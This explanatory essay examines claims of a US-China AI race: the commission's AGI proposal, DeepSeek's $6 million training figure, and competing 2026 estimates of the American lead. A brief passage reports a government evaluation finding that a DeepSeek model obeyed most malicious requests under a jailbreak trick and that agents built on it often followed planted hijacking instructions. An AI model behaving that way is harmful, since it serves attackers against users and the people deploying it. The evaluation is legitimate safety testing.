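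Lovely's own evidence about Chinese intentions was mixed. He noted that the 2017 target for China's core AI industry, about $190 billion in today's money, was not much above a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese market in 2030, and below the $224 billion forecast for the American one. To him this looked like ordinary industrial policy. But a seven-year-old sales target shows little about whether the government wanted AGI in 2024. His more recent evidence was somewhat better. In July 2024 the Communist Party published a document that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, read as the clearest sign yet that its leaders were worried about AI safety. Lovely warned, though, that governments like to exaggerate how cooperative they are.

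He compared the recommendation to the missile gap. The two are similar in that Americans inferred a huge program from a rival's ambitions and general abilities. But the agencies that overestimated Soviet missiles had at least observed missile tests. The commission's own comparison, to the Manhattan Project, is odder because that project also began from a mistaken fear about a rival.

#### What a defender could say

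The possibility of secret evidence cannot support Helberg's confidence. A defender of the commission could argue that a public report is a poor place to look for evidence of a secret program, since commissioners may have seen classified material and a Chinese government that wanted AGI would have good reason to hide it. But if Helberg had secret evidence, he could have said that it existed without revealing it. Altman's promise of evidence in 2017 shows the risk of taking such claims on trust.

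A better defense is to drop the claim that China is racing and argue that the United States should hurry anyway. Chinese companies might reach AGI without a national program by following American work closely, or they might steal it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses the commission's proposal, holds that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, China's intentions matter less than how quickly it could act on what it learned.

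This argument is more serious, but it supports a different remedy. A country worried about theft should protect its laboratories, because racing ahead with poor security gives thieves more to steal. A country worried about a close follower also needs to know what it would do with a short lead. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Lovely reprinted, asked supporters of the race what decisive action America would take if it reached AGI a year before China, and China then declared an emergency and started its own crash program. Gwern listed options such as large-scale sabotage, licensing the technology to China, or just enjoying the economic growth, and doubted that anyone in favor of racing had chosen one.

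A year's lead might be valuable even without a plan if AGI itself sped up further research and so lengthened the lead. But that is a claim about the technology, and the commission would have needed to argue for it.

### Is China racing to AGI?

People who say China is racing to build AGI sometimes mean that the Chinese government has a crash program, and sometimes that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

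There is little public evidence that China's government has a crash program to build AGI, and a good deal of evidence against it. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's current AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get industries to use AI, above all to help the economy and cope with an aging population. Sheehan sees this as consistent with the party's long-standing view of AI as a tool for goals about five years away. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and gave no single country permanent control of it.

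In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government does mention AGI, saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that Beijing has not committed to any approach. That seems right for now, but the wording also goes beyond the three goals of 2017, and someone looking for early signs of a policy change would be justified in noting it. The translation adds some uncertainty, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which sounds much less dramatic.

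The Chinese government's use of computing power is better evidence of its plans than the words it chooses. A state project to build AGI with today's methods would need an enormous number of advanced chips under common control, and China has too few to meet demand. Transformer reports no concerted government effort to pool them. This is strong evidence against a very large program but only weak evidence against a small one, as was the failure to find Soviet launch sites in 1960.

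The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, so it's wrong to claim that nobody in China is trying. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts, in its subtitle, China's long-term developmental goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. That description fits the Chinese government better than it fits DeepSeek.

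But their resources are much smaller than their ambitions. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, compared with $13 billion for OpenAI from Microsoft alone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are instead competing on efficiency, adoption, and AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because the government wants them to. Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree with the American view that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks an AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

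American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, though, so low spending does not prove low ambition. It also does not prove that the companies will fail. DeepSeek's R1 model, released two months after the commission's report, persuaded many Americans that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the frontier with far less money.

R1 also made some of the reassuring evidence look outdated. Gwern had quoted the physicist Steve Hsu, who returned from meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 saying that China had no AI Manhattan Project and that nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on training one model without clear orders from the top. Hsu was persuasive because he had been predicting for years that Chinese science would overtake the West. But he was describing attitudes before R1, and attitudes can change in a few months, so anyone who cites him in late 2026 to show that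 China is not interested is using outdated evidence.

Hsu also reported that many Chinese were quietly confident they could let the Americans go first, catch up a few years later, and make most of the money. If he was right, China did not need to race to compete. That should worry American companies, but a crash program to reach AGI sooner would do little to prevent it.

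## DeepSeek R1 and the figure of six million dollars, 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V3 in December 2024 and another, R1, on January 20, 2025. R1 reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, much like OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024. A week after R1 came out, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in a day. Investors had read that DeepSeek trained R1 for less than $6 million, a small fraction of what American companies were spending. That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3 and covered only the last stage of work on that model.

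### What Washington expected

In January 2025 many people in Washington already talked as if China were close behind. Transformer reports that President Biden's senior advisers told Axios they had planned every move to keep China from winning at AI. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

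Others were more relaxed. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* notes that many experts had thought for years that China could not keep up because it lacked advanced chips, leading researchers and computing power. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just co-written an article arguing that China's best AI chips were substantially worse than those of Nvidia, the leading American designer. DeepSeek's work was consistent with that claim, since it trained its models on Nvidia chips.

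There had been plenty of warning about DeepSeek. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, point out that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had been writing about the company for months. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's research was public and its use of American chips well known, yet American officials were caught off guard. They had also been surprised in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than they expected. According to Fist, the government had no technical team to study foreign models, so officials first reacted to DeepSeek's own account of what it had done.

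### How DeepSeek calculated the cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company multiplied the processors' total running hours by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800. It used the same method for R1 in an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
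|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

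DeepSeek wrote directly below the V3 total that it included "only the official training" and left out earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much it matters.) The total uses a rental price to estimate the cost of the chips during the two months of training, but includes nothing for the rest of the year or for salaries. It probably also leaves out the training of an early R1 model whose output DeepSeek used to help tune V3, since 5,000 hours can hardly have covered that too.

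DeepSeek did not publish R1's own cost until September 2025, so the journalists who wrote in January that R1 cost less than $6 million were using V3's figure. The amount was still right, because DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 and the two costs add up to $5.87 million. Most of the journalists did not mention what the figure excluded, but Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, noted that it omitted research and experiments.

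The number of GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas that predict how much computing a model needs from its size and the amount of text it learns from. For V3, the formulas give about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million. This is only a partial check, because outsiders can measure the model's size but must rely on DeepSeek's own report for the amount of text.

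### What the company had spent

Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. They put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run them. DeepSeek shared these machines with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which also used them for trading. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, guessed that 50,000 such chips would cost about $1 billion, but he relied on press reports and SemiAnalysis, so his figure is not really independent of theirs.

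Some people then made the opposite mistake by overstating the cost. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* presented a $1.3 billion estimate for servers in its headline as the cost of training. But a company uses its servers for years, to train many models and to answer users' questions. The cost of V3 with its research included must be between $6 million and the price of all the hardware, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows the figure.

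The most misleading comparison was between the cost of DeepSeek's final training run and the entire budgets of American companies. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model closest to V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By the same measure, V3 had cost several times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than hundreds of times less.

Amodei also argued that a saving of this size was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, by enough to account for another factor of two. On those assumptions, V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet without beating the trend.

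Fist's figures suggest that DeepSeek was ahead of the trend. He treated V3 and Sonnet as roughly equal on benchmarks, and estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. At Amodei's rate, costs should have fallen only by a factor of about two and a half in that time. Whether DeepSeek was ahead therefore depends largely on how good V3 was, and Amodei was not a neutral judge of that because his company sold Sonnet.

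### One model, several policies

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on January 27 that R1 showed Trump had been "right to rescind" Biden's executive order on AI. The 2023 order had imposed rules on companies developing powerful models and directed federal agencies to study the technology's effects. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes Sacks's complaint that the order "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

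Trump had revoked the order on January 20, the day R1 came out. Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* notes that he was keeping a campaign promise, and he had won the election before DeepSeek released even V3. R1 could therefore only justify the decision afterwards. That justification needed evidence that the order had slowed American companies, which a Chinese model's test scores could not provide. Meyer adds that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies, so DeepSeek had not been working in an unregulated country.

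OpenAI cited R1 in March, when it responded to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. In the submission, signed by its head of global affairs, the company conceded that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" but said DeepSeek showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing" (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI asked for federal protection from state AI laws, the freedom to train on copyrighted material, help with building data centers, and looser limits on chip exports to friendly countries. R1 is hardly evidence for most of these requests. It does not show, for instance, that copyright or state laws had held American companies back.

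Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Patel and colleagues say that High-Flyer funded DeepSeek with its own money because outside investors weren't interested. Whether the state controls DeepSeek is a harder question, since any Chinese company has to obey the government's demands. The submission's list of possible security rules for data centers in friendly countries included a ban on Chinese models that violate users' privacy. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) describes the submission as a company asking its government to ban a competitor.

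Amodei instead concluded that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on better models, so the country with more chips still wins. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which China could not get if the controls held. DeepSeek's chief executive had given him some support by saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But a poor model from DeepSeek would also have supported the controls, as a sign that they were working, so it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against them.

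Opponents thought R1 proved the controls futile, because scarcity had only forced Chinese engineers to be inventive. Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, has called them "misguided". Sam Bresnick of CSET answered in Meyer's article that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and would need another year or two to have their full effect. R1 was also trained on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success was better evidence about the original rules than about the stricter ones that had replaced them.

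Trump, OpenAI and Amodei had all favored these policies before R1 was released. Trump called R1 "a wake-up call" on January 27. The Internet Governance Project (2025) records that by February 11 he was calling it "a very good development" that would make AI cheaper.

### Had China caught up?

DeepSeek's costs were impossible to verify, but anyone with enough computing power could download its models and test them. By DeepSeek's own account, V3 was about as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was stronger in mathematics, weaker on facts in English, and slightly behind Sonnet in software engineering. But GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, so V3 had roughly matched models that were more than half a year old.

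R1 was closer to the frontier. It roughly matched o1 on reasoning about four months after OpenAI announced it. Patel and colleagues complain that DeepSeek reported only benchmarks on which R1 led. They also note that OpenAI had already published much better results for o3, o1's successor, and that a month before R1, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model of similar quality, which attracted almost no attention.

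Estimates of the lag depended on which models people compared. Sacks, in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, compared R1 with o1 and put the American lead at three to six months. Fist and Amodei compared V3 with Sonnet, and Fist estimated a lag of about eight months while Amodei estimated seven to ten. Amodei and SemiAnalysis both expected the shorter lag in reasoning to be temporary, because companies had only just begun training models to reason and a small amount of spending at that stage produced a large improvement.

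Later in 2025, Sacks was still saying that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*, while he argued for fewer AI regulations. In January he had said that Chinese companies were catching up "very, very fast", and if that had been true, his estimate of the gap should have shrunk since.

### The government's own test

The Action Plan that Trump's administration published in July 2025 told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, to evaluate Chinese ones. This filled part of the gap Fist had complained about. CAISI published its first results on September 30, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes. It had run three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks:

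- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.
- One of the American models cost 35 percent less to use than V3.1, on average, for similar performance.
- DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The American models obeyed 8 percent.
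- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and credited Trump's Action Plan for the evaluation. He was citing DeepSeek's lag to praise Trump's AI policy, whereas in January another member of the administration had defended that policy by pointing to how close DeepSeek was to American AI.

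The test results are useful, and far better evidence than anyone in government had in January, but they do not fully support Lutnick's summary. CAISI had tested only one Chinese developer, so it could not determine how far behind China's best model was. The gaps between models also depended on the test, so citing only MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, or only Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would be selective. In a comparison of seven models that NIST later published using the same method, scores ranged from 85.5 to 90.2 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 16.7 to 73.5 percent on Cybench.

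Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* points out that CAISI did not test V3.2, which DeepSeek released that same week. CAISI could hardly have tested it in time, but its results did not cover DeepSeek's newest model when they came out. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* draws attention to the phrase "adversary AI", which is an odd choice for a technical agency if it wants readers abroad to trust its measurements. The finding on price covered only what customers pay to use a model, not what DeepSeek spent on training. It also did not last, and by 2026 NIST was reporting that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to run than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

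### What DeepSeek did show

DeepSeek's engineering was still impressive. Meta had used 30.84 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that V3 performed as well or better after about an eleventh of the GPU hours, on inferior chips. Most of the savings came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It also compresses its working memory of a conversation, which cuts the memory needed by about 93 percent, according to Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek had introduced that technique in May 2024, in a model that few Americans noticed.

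DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by giving it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and rewarding correct answers, without showing it any examples of human reasoning. This training raised its success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. According to DeepSeek, training R1-Zero and R1 together took about a twentieth of the computing time needed for V3. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek didn't disclose how much computing R1 took because the amount was large. Amodei had guessed that R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed, and he seems to have been right.

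So the people who had dismissed China were wrong. A company with about 150 employees had built a model only months behind the best American ones and given it away, which no one who relied on China's shortage of chips would have predicted. Amodei thought the savings were in line with the existing trend, but he still considered it significant that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate them.

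### The figure after 2025

The V3 figure cannot go out of date in the ordinary sense, because the training run it describes is over, but writers kept citing it without the sentence about what it excludes. *LLMs4All*, an academic survey from September 2025, gives the cost of training V3 as $5.6 million and does not mention the exclusions. The same month, news outlets reported R1's own training cost of $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this came on top of about $6 million for the underlying model, while CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* put only the smaller number in its headline.

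In 2026 SAN reported that DeepSeek had made R1 in two months, for less than $6 million, with chips "it wasn't even supposed to have". Two months is roughly how long the main training of V3 took, and DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, includes a case in which an AI model misattributed the $5.6 million figure while checking a sentence about V3's cost. The model correctly identified that the number of hours in the sentence was a thousand times too high. But it also described the $5.6 million as an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper, which gives the figure on its fifth page.

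Some researchers have stopped reporting costs this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an American open-weight model, cites the V3 figure as a typical example of reducing the cost of training to a single dollar figure, and instead reports how long the work took. To choose one setting for one stage of tuning, the Olmo team ran four versions at once, each on 256 GPUs, for 36 hours. These runs used about 37,000 GPU hours, seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's final tuning, and DeepSeek's total excludes work of this kind.

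*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own models, lists $5.576 million for V3 in a table of costs. A government that budgeted that amount for a similar model could pay for the final training run, but not for the research that has to come first.

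## Measuring the US lead over China in spring 2026

Three estimates of the American lead in AI appeared within three weeks in April and May 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the lead at 2.7 percent. DeepSeek released its V4 model on April 24, and the company's own test results implied an American lead of about two months. On May 1 CAISI, the US government's testing body, put the lead at about eight months. The research group Epoch AI had calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

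Each estimate compared different models on different evidence:

| Lead | Chinese model | American model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 percent | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Users' votes, as of March 2026 |
| About 2 months | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported |
| About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5, the closest match | Benchmarks in five subjects, some of them private |
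| 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | The best on each day | The best on each day | An index of many benchmarks, 2023 to 2025 |

### What 2.7 percent means

The 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. The difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

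share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. By the formula, this 39-point lead means voters with a preference should choose the American model about 55.6 percent of the time.

Stanford HAI instead divided the 39 points by 1,464 to get 2.7 percent. But Elo ratings, like Celsius temperatures, have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, its predictions would not change, but the gap would become 8.4 percent (39 divided by 464). Subtracting 1,400 would make it 61 percent. The percentage therefore adds no information about the models beyond the 39-point gap.

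The 56 to 44 split on Arena measures which answers people prefer on the questions they choose to ask. Many of those questions are easy enough for both models, and voters often cannot tell whether the answer to a hard one is correct. Two models could therefore split the vote this closely even if one were much better at difficult programming. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site, since some developers can try out several versions of a model or get more of Arena's data than others.

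Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", but its own figures show that the gap had grown over the previous year, from 5 points to 39. The 5-point gap was between DeepSeek's R1 and the top American model in February 2025, and it corresponds to the American model winning 51 percent of the votes between them. The same list of findings describes the 49-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones as having "reopened", although that lead was just 10 points larger than the gap between the countries.

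The conclusion makes more sense over a longer period. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the top American model had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the top Chinese one fewer than 1,000, a gap that would give the American model about 85 percent of the votes. The lead has almost disappeared since then, although it has grown almost eightfold since February 2025. Newspaper readers mostly got the comparison with 2023. The words "nearly erased" in the headline came from Stanford's own summary and were not the reporter's exaggeration.

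### What DeepSeek said about itself

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that V4's reasoning results suggested it trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It ranked V4 above two American models that were four to five months old, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and slightly below two that were about two months old, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, DeepSeek's internal tests put V4 close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

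The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's published benchmark scores, on which V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some of those scores, listed in trilogyai's *The Gap Closes Again*, support that reading. V4 scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, against 88.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one mathematics competition it scored 95.2, between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94.7 and GPT-5.4's 97.7.

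But DeepSeek also published results on which V4 was clearly behind. V4 scored 57.9 on a test of factual knowledge where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6, and 67.9 on a test of longer programming tasks where GPT-5.4 scored 75.1. DeepSeek therefore claimed less for V4 than some of the people who used its numbers. Its comparison was slightly out of date from the start, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the day before V4.

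### How CAISI measured ability

CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams. The theory estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the version it used, the chance that a model completes a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty:

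chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. This is essentially Arena's formula with a task in place of the opposing model.

CAISI scaled its ability scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success on any given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 a score of 800, each with a margin of error of 28. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 should have about 12.5 times V4's odds of success on any given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5).

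How much this matters in percentage points depends on how hard the task is:

| V4 succeeds | GPT-5.5 should succeed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 58% | 48 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 97% | almost 100% | 3 |

The same difference in ability can therefore look very large on a hard test and almost disappear on an easy one. The main advantage of this method over averaging percentages is that its estimate of V4's ability should not change much with the difficulty of the test.

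It also has a weakness, because it assigns each model a single ability level for all tasks. V4 has an unusual mix of strengths. CAISI rated it 199 points below Claude Opus 4.6. With that gap, V4's odds of success on every task should be about a third of Opus 4.6's, but V4 scored higher on all three mathematics tests. A single score averages a model's strengths and weaknesses, so it depends on which subjects the testers include.

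### Choosing the tests

CAISI published V4's results on nine benchmarks. The table orders them by subject and difficulty, starting with the tests on which the models' scores are closest.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 | V4 behind GPT-5.5 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
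| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |

A speaker could selectively cite real results from the government table to argue either that China had caught up or that it was far behind. On the first four tests, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 3 points and beats Claude Opus 4.6 by about 2 points. On the last three, it trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points.

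Quoting all nine benchmarks still leaves the choice of how to weight them. The average gap is 14 points if every benchmark counts equally and 20 points if every subject does. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally when it calculated its ability scores. That seems sensible, because otherwise adding more mathematics tests would make the gap look smaller without any change in the models. But counting hacking and mathematics as one-fifth of ability each is still a judgment.

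The first four tests are also the least informative. GPT-5.5 scores between 96 and 100 percent on them, so a better model could hardly score higher, a problem researchers call saturation. The three hard tests leave room for the models to differ, which is a good reason to consider them, whichever country does better on them.

#### The objection to private tests

Outsiders cannot check two of those three hard tests, because the questions are not public. CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and had not yet published a detailed description of it. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a set that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private. CAISI also compiled the hacking test, using 285 difficult challenges from an Arizona State University platform, and estimated V4's score from only some of them.

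CAISI responds that it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose any for their results. That would rule out picking benchmarks after seeing the scores, but the list could still be unbalanced. CAISI knew from its 2025 tests that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software engineering and cybersecurity, though a government body concerned with security would have wanted to test those subjects anyway.

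An advantage of private tests is that developers cannot train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers try harder to raise their scores on public ones. DeepSeek's choice of mostly public tests could therefore have made V4 look stronger than it is, even if the company reported every result honestly.

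V4's low scores are unlikely to come from a basic mistake in how CAISI ran it, because CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond. But GPQA-Diamond only tests question answering. On the hacking and programming tests, each model worked through a simple agent program with a limited number of tokens, and both V4 and the American models might have done better with different tools.

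The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's results, which suggested that Chinese models were losing ground, with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that showed a roughly constant gap. It also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That suspicion is reasonable, since the commerce secretary had used CAISI's 2025 results to praise the president. But CAISI's estimate that V4 performs about as well as GPT-5 holds up well. Epoch AI, which is not part of the government, later gave V4 149.2 points and GPT-5 150 on its own index.

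### How points become months

Researchers express a lead in months by asking how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is today. They need a dated list of scores and a rule for deciding when two models are equally good, and the choice of rule can change the answer by several months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. The top American score was 150.0 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and 150.3 in October, when GPT-5 Pro was the leader. Gemini 3 Pro raised the top American score to 153.1 on November 18, and by April 23, 2026, it was 161.7. V4 scored 149.2, and Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released four days before V4, scored 151.0.

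The next table applies three possible rules to these scores, as of April 24, 2026:

| When a Chinese model counts as level | V4's lag | Kimi K2.6's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Its score matches the best American score of the time | 8½ months | 5 months |
| Its score comes within one point | 6½ months | 5 months |
| Its score matches the American trend line | 9 months | 8 months |

V4 and Kimi K2.6 are less than two index points apart, and their margins of error overlap, so they may be equally good. But the first rule puts V4 eight and a half months behind and Kimi K2.6 only five. This is because the best American score rose in steps and hardly changed between August and November 2025. Kimi K2.6 scored just above that plateau, and V4 just below it. A trend line smooths out the steps, so the two models' lags are closer together when measured against it.

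The measured lag therefore also depends on which Chinese model is tested. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Treating V4's eight-month lag as the lag of Chinese AI in general assumes that no unevaluated Chinese model was better.

#### Why eight points can equal four months

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. These figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch AI also found that the best scores had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain should take about seven months.

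Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times, each time using a random sample of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. An open model that was probably worse could therefore count as having caught up, which shortened the lag. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the lag was six months.

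The 8 points, by contrast, are the average difference between the best estimates. The remaining month or so probably comes from the uneven pace of progress. The best score rose by about 8 points in the five months between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, faster than the long-run trend. Rounding may also account for part of that month.

Four months is a fair estimate of how far back one has to go to find closed models that can't be clearly distinguished from open ones, but a poor estimate of how long open models would take to catch up. Epoch AI itself compared the 8-point gap to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

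Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. First, open models perform worse on private tests. Second, the index includes only models with enough public results, and leading American companies do not always release their best models, as with Mythos Preview.

#### What the seven-month average covers

To compare the two countries, Epoch AI used the second rule in the table, counting models as equal if they were within one point. It calculated the lag for every day since 2023, and the average was seven months. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed the original GPT-4.

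The newest models in that data came out in December 2025. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old, so the lag was already longer than the average. By late April 2026 it had fallen to about five months by the same rule, because of Kimi K2.6. The average was correct for the period it covered, but it did not measure the lead in spring 2026.

Even the Arena ratings can be converted roughly into months. The top American rating rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, a lead of 39 points, or 2.7 percent, is worth about five months, which sounds much less like a tie than the percentage does. The estimate is crude because Arena's ratings depend on which models and voters take part.

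Most of the evidence is consistent with a lead of five to nine months in late April 2026. DeepSeek's range of three to six months overlaps with that. The estimate of two months looks too short, since it depends on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report.

### Chinese models and open models

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, though people often treat them as the same. The two are related because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. But in March 2026 the best Chinese model on Arena was not open-weight, and it was 10 points ahead of the best open-weight model, GLM-5, which was also Chinese. Stanford HAI therefore found a smaller lead for the United States over China than for closed models over open ones.

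The best open-weight models on Epoch AI's index in early 2026 were Chinese. China's best model is at least as good as its best open one, so by any single rule China could not have been further behind than open models were. Yet Epoch's published lags are seven months for China and four for open models, because the two figures cover different periods and use different rules. Comparing them therefore can't establish that the gap shrank from seven months to four. According to Epoch, the open-weight lag had grown slightly, from an average of three months up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

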